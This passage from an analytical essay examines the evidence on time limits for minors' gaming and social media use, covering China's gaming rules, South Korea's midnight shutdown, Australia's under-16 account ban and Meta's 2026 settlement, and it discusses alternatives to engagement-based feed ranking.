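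The system's weak point is that the database can confirm whose ID was entered, but not that the owner is the one playing. China Daily's *New curbs safeguard minors playing online games* describes a high-school student in Changsha who registered with her mother's card. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, add that minors buy or borrow accounts and trick relatives into passing face scans for them. Others switch their iPhone's region to Hong Kong or use a VPN to hide their location. Some parents lend their ID cards, according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective*. The games company Tencent uses facial recognition to catch children who play as their parents.

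### Seven billion hours without ages

The largest study of these rules found no sign that they worked. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China, by 2.4 billion player profiles in more than a million games, from 11 weeks before the 2019 rule began to 11 weeks after.

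The researchers counted a profile as playing heavily in a given week if it played for at least four hours a day on at least six days. On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily before the rule and 0.88% after it, so the odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high after the rule. Before seeing the data, the researchers had set a factor of 2.0 as the smallest change they would consider meaningful. They therefore interpreted the increase as no practical change rather than a sign that the rule had backfired. The 2021 rule did no better in a similar comparison, in which the share of profiles playing heavily rose from 0.44% to 0.59%.

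Unity's records contain no ages, so every figure mixes minors with adults, whom the rules don't cover. This makes the findings weaker evidence against hard limits than they would be if the researchers had known which players were minors. Suppose minors hold 20% of the profiles and play exactly as adults do. If the rule halves their heavy play, the total falls by only 10%, from 0.77% to 0.69%. The researchers were looking for a much larger change, one big enough to halve the odds.

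| Minors' share of heavy play | Fall in the total if minors' heavy play halves | Fall in the total if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |

Even a rule that ended all heavy play by minors would have reached the threshold only if minors had accounted for about half of all heavy play. The first row, probably the most realistic, uses Tencent's figure for minors' share of playing time in September 2020, which Zendle and colleagues cite as a rough guide to their own data.

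The study also could not have detected an effect below the threshold. With billions of profiles, sampling error is tiny, but heavy play also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the law. The ratio between single weeks before and after the rule ranged from 0.61 to 1.68, and heavy play rose more in Russia, Poland and Sweden than in China over the same period. A fall of 3%, or even 10%, would be hard to detect amid changes this large.

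Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that minors may have played less while adults played more, but they consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their data give little reason to prefer that explanation, because the totals would look much the same if the rule had worked. The records also treat each game separately, so a child who plays two games for two hours each appears as two players, neither of them heavy. Most of the games come from small developers, which may be less able than Tencent to check IDs.

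### Studies that could identify minors

*Restricting Video Games in China*, by the economist Zhejian Wang (2026), uses a smaller dataset, but one that includes ages. It uses a national survey to compare how minors' and young adults' behaviour changed after the 2021 rule. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new app or a lockdown. The rule sharply reduced minors' gaming and their time online, although compliance was incomplete.

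An earlier draft of Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* gives the size of these effects among high-school students: time online fell by 56 minutes a day from an average of 259, and the share who played games at all fell by 10 or 11 percentage points from 58%.

The 56-minute estimate may be too high. By the draft's own figures, a typical high-school student had been playing for about 74 minutes a day, and the 2021 rule allows an average of 26. Perfect compliance would have cut play by only 48 minutes, and compliance was far from perfect. Students who lost their games may also have spent less time chatting about them online, which could explain some of the difference. But the survey relied on people's estimates of their own use, covered fewer than a thousand students in each round, and took place during the pandemic, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

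Wang found that the limits led to no detectable improvement in students' school performance and no clear increase in study time. Wang also examined the results of a mock exam that 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou sat on the same day in January 2022. Some had turned 18 the previous September and had been free of the limits for months, while others were still 17. If gaming lowered scores, they should have declined with each extra month without limits, but Wang found no robust effect.

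The government said it wanted to prevent addiction and protect minors' health, so flat exam scores don't mean that the rule failed to meet its aims. The health results are a bigger problem for the rule, because Wang found no clear gains in physical health and tentative signs of worse mental wellbeing.

Tencent's own figures show a much larger drop in play. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of time spent on its games in China in September 2020, but only 0.7% in September 2021, the first month of the new rule. The 2019 rule already applied in the earlier month, so the drop measures the stricter rule's additional effect. The share was again 0.7% in July 2022, and Tencent said that minors' playing time had fallen by 92% in a year. By comparison, TikTok's prompt had reduced teenagers' use by 1.4%.

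But Tencent can count only the minors it recognises, so a child who plays on a parent's account appears in its figures as an adult. According to Wang's draft, reports from parents and students suggest that about a third of minors have used a parent's account to get around the restrictions. Suppose the minors responsible for a third of the original playing time switched to such accounts and played as much as before. Of every 6.4 hours that minors used to play, 2.1 would now count as adult play and 0.7 as minors' play. Minors' real playing time would have fallen by 56%, not the apparent 89%. Even then, the rule would have had a far greater effect than any voluntary tool for which a company has released figures.

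Tencent still wanted people to play, but it had little to gain from letting minors in. Minors accounted for only 4.8% of what players spent on its Chinese games in September 2020. The company also needed government licences for new games, and the government approved none between July 2021 and April 2022. Tencent gained something from each extra hour a minor played, but much less than it stood to lose if it was caught allowing it. A company that depends more on teenagers, or has less to fear from its regulator, might choose differently.

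### The dispute over heavy players

Average figures could hide a failure among the heavy players who worried the government most. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, surveyed 430 young people who had played online games for at least two hours a day before the 2021 rule. Three months after it began, 14% said they got around it with a relative's identity, and 3% said they rented someone else's account. The 66 people who did either tended to be heavier players, having previously averaged 265 minutes a day, compared with about 201 for the others. Still, about 85% of those surveyed said they had not broken the rule.

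In *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, the legal scholar Leon Xiao (2025) objects that the study ignored the 2019 rule. Anyone who played for two hours a day was already breaking that rule, he points out, so the sample consisted entirely of what he calls "counterplayers". He is right that they can't represent Chinese teenagers in general. But if they answered truthfully, people who had ignored a 90-minute limit mostly obeyed a much stricter one, so the second rule was more effective for them than the first.

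Reported compliance with China's gaming limit may be overstated. In their reply, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) analysed a broader sample of 2,715 pupils, averaging just under 11 years old, and reported that 93.6% complied and that average play fell from 60 to 43.5 minutes a day. But 43.5 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the law normally allows three. If every compliant pupil had used the full three hours, the other 6.4% would have had to play for about five hours a day to produce that average. The researchers note that the total may include offline games, which the law doesn't cover. Some pupils may also have said they complied when they didn't.

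Other surveys found smaller changes. Yang and colleagues studied 459 rural adolescents, whose smartphone gaming fell from about 3.0 to 2.4 hours a week. The study had no comparison group, and its first questionnaire went out in September 2021, after the new rule took effect.

The school calendar can also produce a drop in use that looks like an effect of the law. *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy on problematic use* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 546 students through a summer holiday, a school term and a winter holiday. Their internet use fell during the term and partly recovered in the winter. With only the first two surveys, the drop might have looked like an effect of the gaming rule rather than of going back to school. Tencent's comparison of one September with the next avoids this problem.

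In November 2022 a government-run industry body declared gaming addiction among minors "basically resolved" because more than 75% of young gamers played for less than three hours a week, up from 68% in 2021. By this official count, about a quarter still reached or exceeded the three hours that the law allows in a normal week.

### Whether the time went to short videos

People who expect limits to fail often predict that users will simply move to another app. The Chinese rules covered online games but not short videos, so they offer a good test. In the survey of heavy players, 59% said that they watched short videos when they wanted to play but couldn't. In addition, 23% played games without a limit, and 36% played sports. (They could choose several answers.)

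Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy increased short-video use, but they didn't measure how much the players had watched before. Someone who watched an hour a day both before and after the policy would also have ticked that box. The China Project notes that the industry body's report found more use of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, among minors in 2022. Among the ways minors in the survey said they used the time saved from gaming, studying came fifth and outdoor activities seventh, behind social media, texting friends and Douyin. But Douyin use might have risen even without the gaming rule.

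Wang's draft compares minors with adults and finds no shift to short videos, but the survey asked only whether people watched them and whether they did so daily. A boy who went from 20 minutes of videos a day to 60 would have given the same answers both times. The extra 40 minutes would still have counted toward his total time online, and minors' total time online fell. Minors may therefore have spent some of their lost gaming time on short videos, but probably not most of it.

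Wang's study of iPhone apps used estimated revenue because data on use were not available. Revenue from games that Apple rates as suitable from age nine fell by about 12% compared with apps that aren't games. Revenue from book apps rose by 23%, while the rise for social media apps could have been due to chance. Revenue is a poor measure of whether teenagers switched from games to other apps, because they can watch short videos for hours without paying.

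### South Korea's midnight shutdown

South Korea restricted when children could play online games instead of how long. From 2011 to 2021, its shutdown law, often called the Cinderella law, barred online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m.

Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of survey data suggesting that the restrictions did not reduce total playing time. Yang and colleagues mention reports that internet use declined only in the first two years, and say that South Korea abolished the law because it was outdated and basically ineffective.

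Total use is a poor measure of whether a night block works, however, since families in the British pilot reported better sleep even though daytime use hardly changed. A better test of the Korean law would compare the bedtimes of 15-year-olds, whom it covered, with those of 16-year-olds, who were exempt. It would also show whether children used a parent's account after midnight, or closed the game and stayed up doing something else.

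### Australia's ban on accounts

Since December 2025, Australian law has required major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The law doesn't limit time spent on the platforms, and children can still use any that allow access without an account.

The first official data cover only the first three months. They come from a two-year study by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which surveyed more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). The first two rows of the table below give the regulator's figures for under-16s, as reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The third row is the second minus the first, assuming that everyone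 with an account also uses a platform.

| Under-16s who… | December 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| have an account | 52.4% | 42.1% | −10.3 |
| use a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% | −4.4 |
| use a platform without an account | 33.5% | 39.4% | +5.9 |

More than half of the fall in account holding was thus offset by a rise in use without an account. This may still be an improvement, because a child without an account gets no account notifications and leaves less history for the ranking model. But the percentages don't measure time spent on the platforms.

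Most of the under-16s who had accounts before the ban either still had them in March or had opened new ones. The regulator blamed the platforms for not using effective age checks. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reported that the Australian government defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages. The comparison is fair in one respect, since a drinking age can be worth having even if some teenagers drink. But it also draws attention to how the platforms check ages.

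Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the country's under-16 social media ban and again three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that about two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or a check based on a photo. Asking users to state their age is weak enforcement because they can lie.

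More than 85% of the under-16s in the study were still using restricted platforms. Depending on the platform, 15% to 19% of adolescents used a fake account, and 9% to 29% used someone else's. Up to 11% used private browsing to get around the restrictions.

Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. If use would have risen in every age group without the ban, the ban had more effect than the younger groups' figures suggest. But teenagers may use social media more as they get older, regardless of the ban, and a sample of 408 leaves few people in each age group.

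Children have shown little sign so far of moving to AI chatbots instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in chatbot use, which isn't surprising, since so few children stopped using social media.

The early Australian results are therefore better evidence about enforcement than about what happens when children actually lose their accounts. China requires companies to use the state's identity database, whereas platforms in Australia have more say over how they check ages, and every effective check loses them users.

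Fines could change that calculation. Suppose a platform earns A$30 million a year from under-16s and expects a 50% chance of the maximum fine if it checks their ages badly (both figures are invented). With the current maximum of A$49.5 million, weak checks would cost it an expected A$24.75 million, less than it earns from the children. In June the government announced plans to double the maximum to A$99 million, which would raise the expected cost to A$49.5 million and make strict checks the cheaper choice. The chance of being fined matters as much as the size of the fine. In March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for failing to comply, and at the end of July it said its investigations were still under way.

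## The two-hour limit in Meta's 2026 settlement

Australian law requires platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts, but largely lets the platforms decide how to check ages. Meta's settlement with the US states specifies many such details, including how often an age check may mistake a teenager for an adult. The settlement is a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge signs, so Meta would be disobeying a court if it broke the terms. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it on 26 August 2026, after more than two years of negotiation, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

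The settlement requires a limit that teenagers can't lift themselves and includes rules against the most obvious ways around it, but it doesn't change what the feed maximizes. Meta doesn't have to introduce the limit until late February 2027, so there are no results yet.

### What Meta has to build

By default, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined. After two hours, the parts of the apps that the limit covers close until midnight, when the count resets. A night block then runs from midnight to 6 a.m., so a teenager who runs out of time at 9 p.m. on Friday can't scroll again until 6 a.m. on Saturday.

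A daily limit can restrict heavy use on single days that a monthly limit would allow. In August, a court in New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for accounts of under-18s. A boy who scrolls for half an hour each weekday and six hours each on Saturday and Sunday uses about 62 hours a month. That is well within New Mexico's limit, but Meta's daily limit would take four hours from each weekend day.

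The settlement also requires Meta to interrupt users before the limit, with "productive pauses" after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. They must be at least as prominent as examples attached to the agreement and become longer or more prominent as use continues. Unlike the original Take a Break, they will be on by default. Meta must also mute push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, with a few exceptions such as security alerts.

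Only a supervising parent can loosen the daily limit. When a parent does so, Meta must ask whether the change is for today, a week, 30 days or until someone changes it back. A parent who chooses the last option may never think about the limit again, whereas one who chooses "today" has to decide again the next day.

According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, internal Meta data showed that fewer than 1% of young US users were enrolled in parental supervision. Such low enrolment seriously weakens any protection that a parent has to turn on, but it helps keep a limit in place when only a parent can turn it off. However, teenagers can spend more time on Meta's platforms if a parent enrols and lifts the limit, so Meta now has a reason to promote supervision. Virginia hoped its own law would have the same effect. Teenagers may also recruit an older friend as a "parent", so Meta must keep improving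 its checks that supervising parents are adults and restrict how many accounts one parent can supervise.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 27 August 2026 | The agreement takes effect |
| Late October 2026 | Meta and the states choose an auditor |
| Late December 2026 | Pauses, 15-minute notices and the option of a chronological feed |
| Late February 2027 | The two-hour limit and the night block |
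| Late August 2027 | Age checks that meet the first error ceilings |
| Early 2032 at the latest | The two-hour limit and night block may end, unless the stricter second phase applies |

At the start of December 2026, Meta did not yet have to show the pauses or enforce the limit. But since August, the agreement has barred Meta from making misleading claims about how well its safety features for teenagers work.

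### Time that doesn't count

The two-hour limit doesn't count time spent messaging, changing settings or watching videos of at least 22 minutes, roughly the length of a half-hour television episode without advertisements. Meta can't exempt short clips by joining them together or padding them with a still image.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old spends 100 minutes scrolling through her feed, 40 minutes messaging friends and 30 minutes watching one long video. She uses Meta's apps for 170 minutes, but only the 100 minutes of scrolling count toward the two-hour limit. She sees the pauses at 60 and 90 minutes and never reaches the limit. If she had only scrolled through her feed, the limit would have stopped her after 120 minutes.

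These exemptions have good reasons behind them. Cutting teenagers off from group chats with friends harms them in a different way than ending a run of short videos does. A teenager halfway through a documentary may be using the app much as an adult watches television.

The exemption for long videos gives Meta a way to recover lost time. If a boy would normally scroll for 150 minutes, the limit cuts 30 minutes. If Meta persuades him to replace 30 minutes of short clips with a 30-minute video, he can still use the app for 150 minutes because only 120 count. PPC Land points out that the agreement rewards Meta for moving teenagers toward longer videos, although the company has recently been selling more advertising around short ones.

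This incentive is the shadow price described earlier, so it applies only to teenagers who would otherwise reach the limit. Meta could act on it by giving long videos more weight in the ranking formula.

The limit's effect depends heavily on how many teenagers would exceed two hours of use that counts toward it. Total time on the apps is a poor guide because it includes exempt use. The states also argued that Meta had skewed its figures for time spent on Instagram and Facebook downward, and a judge then ordered Meta to supply updated figures (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL*).

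In TikTok's experiment with a 60-minute prompt, teenagers who didn't get the prompt averaged about 109 minutes a day, so a two-hour limit there would have affected only those with above-average use. As a rough guide to scale, if 20% of teenagers would otherwise exceed Meta's limit by an hour each, perfect enforcement would reduce average use across all teenagers by 12 minutes a day. If only 5% would, the reduction would be three minutes, which is still about twice what TikTok's prompt achieved. In either case, all of the reduction would come from the heaviest users.

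### Keeping teenagers from getting around it

The age checks have numerical targets. The ceilings below are the largest share of teenagers that a check may wrongly classify as adults.

| Age check | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed from another company, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Built by Meta, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Built by Meta, within two years | 5% | 10% |

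If error rates were at these ceilings, a licensed check would miss 58 of 1,000 teenagers, and Meta's own first-year check would miss 98, assuming 600 were aged 13 to 15 and 400 were 16 or 17. An accredited outside tester must measure the error rates every year. If Meta properly uses a certified check from another company, the agreement presumes that Meta has complied, which gives Meta a reason to choose the stricter standard.

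A low error rate would mean little if a teenager could keep trying. Suppose a check wrongly passes a 17-year-old on 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of getting through at least once in n attempts is then

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

That gives 47% for six attempts and 88% for twenty. In practice, a face that looks too young in one attempt will probably look too young in the next, so repeated attempts should help less than this. Still, the agreement limits each user to three completed attempts with any one method in a day, four in a month and six in two years, counted across all the accounts Meta can connect to that user.

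Meta must also treat a new user as a teenager, and apply the limit, if it has not assessed their age within 14 days, whatever birth date they gave. If someone who passed as an adult later behaves like a teenager, Meta must check again, and anyone who refuses the second check gets the teenage limits. These rules are much firmer than asking users their age. But the error ceilings don't apply until six months after the two-hour limit is due, so at first the limit may miss many teenagers who have given an adult's birth date.

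Second accounts are harder to deal with. If a teenager has openly linked two accounts, they share the two hours. Meta must also use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to look for unlinked accounts that seem to belong to the same person. Suspected accounts also share the two hours, and a supervising parent receives a notice about them. The agreement requires Meta to keep improving this matching and to give the auditor annual data on its performance, but PPC Land mentions no error ceiling like those for age checks. A spare phone and a new email address might be enough to evade the matching, and an interviewee in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thought that a sufficiently determined teenager would find a way.

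The agreement also restricts what Meta can tell someone who has just run out of time. Meta can't suggest messaging, watching a long video or switching to its other app. It can use a neutral screen to tell the user that other parts of the app remain available, but it can't mention messaging there. Meta must also prevent teenagers from using messaging or settings to get back into the closed parts of the app.

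These rules would stop Meta from using the lockout screen to advertise exempt features. But Meta could still show a badge for unread messages, and it could use launch tests to find which permitted screen keeps the most people in the app. According to PPC Land, the ban on steering also begins only when a teenager reaches the limit, so it wouldn't stop Meta from adding more long videos to the feed during the first hour.

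### The stricter second phase

If Meta's rivals accept similar rules, Meta's daily limit falls to 60 minutes per app and 120 minutes combined, and the night block lengthens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The table applies both phases to three teenagers who each use Meta's apps for 170 minutes a day.

| How the 170 minutes are spent | Lost in the first phase | Lost in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
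| 100 on Instagram's feed, 40 messaging, 30 on a long video | 0 | 40 |
| 55 on Instagram's feed, 45 on Facebook's feed, 40 messaging, 30 on a long video | 0 | 0 |
| 170 on Instagram's feed | 50 | 110 |

The second phase would therefore affect many more teenagers who use only Instagram, but would have no additional daytime effect on those who split their time between the two apps.

The conditions for triggering it are demanding. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) publicly calls on TikTok and YouTube to join the company, but the agreement also names Snap, the owner of Snapchat. All three must take on substantively equivalent duties through a deal with the state concerned, a law, or voluntary rules certified by an independent auditor. They must also accept equally strict age checks and at least five years of outside audits.

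A new app could delay the second phase too. If it has at least 5 million teenage users a month in the United States, and they spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months, its company joins the list of those that must comply. Games and AI chatbots are excluded, even if teenagers spend their evenings on them instead.

TikTok has come closest to following Meta. Besides the time limits mentioned above, its settlement with Alabama requires pauses at the same points as Meta's, Huamani reports, but these terms cover only Alabama. In November, Snap settled with two individual plaintiffs just before a trial, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). Neither Snap nor YouTube appears to have accepted limits like Meta's in any state settlement by early December.

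TikTok's deal could weaken Meta's limit in Alabama. If a state that settled with Meta gives one of the three rivals easier terms on age checks, time limits or auditing, it must adjust Meta's terms to match. Keller considers TikTok's commitments weaker overall. If they are weaker on those points, Alabama may have to relax Meta's terms.

Another clause could instead make the limits stricter. If Meta agrees to a lower daily limit or a longer night block with another state before late August 2028, every state in the settlement gets the same term within 30 days. This discourages Meta from offering one state a stricter limit, but it also means that one successful negotiation could tighten the limit across most of the country.

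### Reconciling $17.1 billion and $18 billion

The Alabama Attorney General's Office put the settlement at $17.1 billion nationwide, while Meta announced a total of about $18 billion. The difference is mainly Texas's separate agreement with Meta, for about $1 billion, which both JURIST and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) include in the larger figure.

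| Payment, in billions of dollars | Guaranteed | Dependent on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Ten installments to 51 states and territories | 11.66 | 5.02 |
| Settlement of older claims about Facebook users' data | 0.46 | – |
| The states' legal and investigation costs | 0.08 | – |
| **Total without Texas** | **12.19** | **5.02** |

The parts add up to $17.2 billion. Leaving out the legal and investigation costs gives $17.1 billion, which is probably how the states reached their figure. Adding Texas to the full amount gives about $18.2 billion.

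Meta says $5.3 billion depends on its rivals, which is also higher than the $5.02 billion in the table. The two figures would agree if 30% of Texas's $1 billion carried similar conditions. Accounts also differ on how much the rivals would have to pay. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that, according to Meta, TikTok and YouTube would split a matching sum. PPC Land reads the agreement as requiring each rival with annual profits above $10 billion to owe a state at least as much as Meta's conditional payments to that state.

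None of these payments depends on whether teenagers use Meta's apps less. Each guaranteed installment is about $1.17 billion, less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Meta has a reason to build the limit because of the court order, but the payment schedule adds no incentive to make it effective.

### The default feed stays the same

By late December, Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed with posts only from accounts they follow or have friended. It must offer the choice soon after it identifies a new teenage account, and again every 90 days unless the user turns off the reminders. It can't preselect the personalised feed or present it as the better choice.

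This is a better offer than a setting hidden in a menu, but teenagers still have to accept it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that fewer than 2% of young users adopted some of Meta's optional safety tools. Regular prompts may lead to higher adoption. Parents can choose the chronological feed for a teenager or require autoplay to stay off, but they must first enrol in supervision.

Everyone else keeps the default algorithmic feed. Mishcon de Reya's *Meta's $18 billion settlement* (2026) lists the fact that this feed is unchanged among the deal's shortcomings. The settlement doesn't specify what the default ranking model may maximize, so during the permitted two hours Meta can still rank posts by expected engagement and change the ranking weights.

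The agreement does place some limits on what the feed shows. For example, Meta must interrupt repeated exposure to posts about subjects such as dieting, muscular bodies and emotional distress. Such posts may be harmful in large numbers even if each one is harmless. PPC Land reports that the agreement treats these measures as already in place on Instagram. They resemble TikTok's practice of spacing out similar videos, and they don't replace the feed's engagement objective.

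### The auditor and Béjar's objection

Meta and a committee of attorneys general together choose the independent auditor who examines Meta's product design. Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough* overstates the change when it praises the deal for having someone other than Meta choose the auditor.

If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a corrective plan within 30 days and, with the auditor's approval, begin carrying it out within 90. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told them that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents won't see the actual data. The auditor must publish a summary of each final report, but the first is due in late 2027 at the earliest.

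This may require little of Meta. For the pauses, for example, Meta must give the auditor data on how they perform among teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and among those who average at least 90, then assess the results and consider changes. If Meta decides against a change and records its reasons, it is still presumed to have complied with the agreement.

Suppose the pauses reduce use by 1.4%, as TikTok's prompt did, and Meta tests a longer pause that reduces use by 10% but annoys many teenagers. Meta could record the annoyance as its reason for keeping the weaker pause. The auditor could object, but the agreement wouldn't require Meta to launch the longer one. It would still give outsiders the kind of evidence they lacked for TikTok's prompt and Take a Break.

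Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer, wants "effectiveness obligations" instead. He told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta should have to produce results substantially different from those of its past efforts, and that an independent party should measure the harm young people experience. The settlement already includes some similar requirements. It sets maximum error rates for age checks and requires processes designed to answer at least 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. But it doesn't require any reduction in sleep loss, compulsive use or unwanted sexual advances.

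An obligation of this kind might use Béjar's earlier survey question about unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. The states could give Meta two years to halve the share of younger teenagers who report them, with an outside organisation running the survey. If a pop-up warning didn't achieve that reduction, Meta would have to try something else, and couldn't comply merely by recording why it had kept the warning.

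Such targets would be harder to write and enforce than a two-hour limit. Teenagers may report more advances because they have learned to recognise them, and their sleep depends on school and home as well as Instagram. Meta would dispute any number the states proposed, and might focus on what the survey measured while neglecting other harms.

Even so, an effectiveness obligation could change the feed without specifying a new objective. In the notation used earlier, Meta would still maximize engagement, E(x), but c(x) would measure harm instead of minutes. A lockout screen after two hours can satisfy a limit on minutes no matter how the feed ranks posts. But if the ranking itself caused much of the harm, Meta might have to change the ranking weights to meet a limit on harm.

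## What happens when the objective itself is changed

People who say that limits fail unless the objective changes assume that a new objective would do better. Companies and researchers have tried several replacements for engagement ranking, with mixed results.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In early 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands. Mark Zuckerberg gave users' wellbeing as one reason. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns inaction at Facebook*, he cited research suggesting that people benefited less from content by brands and publishers. The feed's new metric was "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The television station KEYT reports that likes, comments and replies to event invitations earned different numbers of points, and that the score also depended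 on the relationship between the people involved.

Facebook seemed willing to lose usage to make the change. It told investors in January 2018 that showing fewer viral videos, among other changes, had cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day. But that drop came before MSI launched, so it is weak evidence of the new metric's effect. An internal note from 2019 found that MSI had quickly helped with Facebook's "engagement problem".

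MSI also rewarded posts that started arguments. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that his most divisive posts were doing best. One, about things white people are "guilty of saying", drew 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble attracting readers. Facebook's researchers wrote that the changes were making the feed "an angrier place", and found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage.

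Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades (News Media Alliance). His reply answers the charge that Facebook created the divisions, but it doesn't address whether the company's formula rewarded people for exploiting them.

MSI had two weaknesses as a proxy. A comment earned points whether it thanked the author or insulted them, and publishers could learn what earned points and produce more of it. An ordinary launch test would miss most of the second problem. If Facebook keeps 1% of users on the old formula, publishers still write for the other 99%, so both groups' feeds draw from the same pool of angrier posts.

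Even the tests Facebook ran found little benefit. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the public evidence on such changes. In one 2018 test, the new Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and those Facebook had kept on the old one for six months.

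Facebook presented MSI as a way to improve wellbeing, and a regulator who had asked for a healthier objective in 2018 might have accepted it, even though critics of engagement ranking can fairly object that it was only another measure of engagement.

### Chronological feeds

A company can also stop predicting reactions and show the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Working with Meta, the researchers randomly assigned consenting users to either a chronological feed or the usual one.

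Over three months, the chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. TikTok's 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' use by 1.4%, and the economists' limit-setting tool reduced adults' use by 16%. Changing the feed can therefore reduce use about as much as an effective limit-setting tool, without interrupting users. Some of the time saved may have moved to other apps.

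The effects on content were less welcome. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that people saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues put the rise in the share of untrustworthy content at 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. They point out that the usual feed also penalizes low-quality posts, which a chronological feed mostly doesn't do. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day, but the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher.

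The 2020 trial found no significant effect on polarization or other political attitudes. Garcia (2023) wrote in a *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, that the election studies "expose the limits" of changing feeds to make people less polarized.

A later trial on X suggests why removing an algorithm may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy became more conservative. People who moved the other way hardly changed their views. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* attributes the difference to accounts that users had followed while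 the algorithm was on and kept following after it was off.

In the Facebook trial, three months without the algorithmic feed changed little. Its participants had also used that feed before the trial began, so the null result doesn't rule out earlier effects. A teenager who accepts the chronological feed that Meta must soon offer will likewise start with a list of accounts that the old feed influenced.

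### Why clicks can misstate preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company that sincerely wants to give people what they want can still fail if it learns only from what they do. The paper compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

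Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, there is a probability p, which they call "moreishness", that the impulsive self demands another and the user watches it without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self remains interested after each video with probability q. While interested, it gets an average value v from each video. Watching each video also means giving up W, the value of whatever the user could have done instead.

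The expected number of videos in a session is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first part counts the videos the user wants, and the second counts those watched after the reflective self has lost interest. The expected net value to the user is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the user stays away. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos watched | Net value to the user |
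|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

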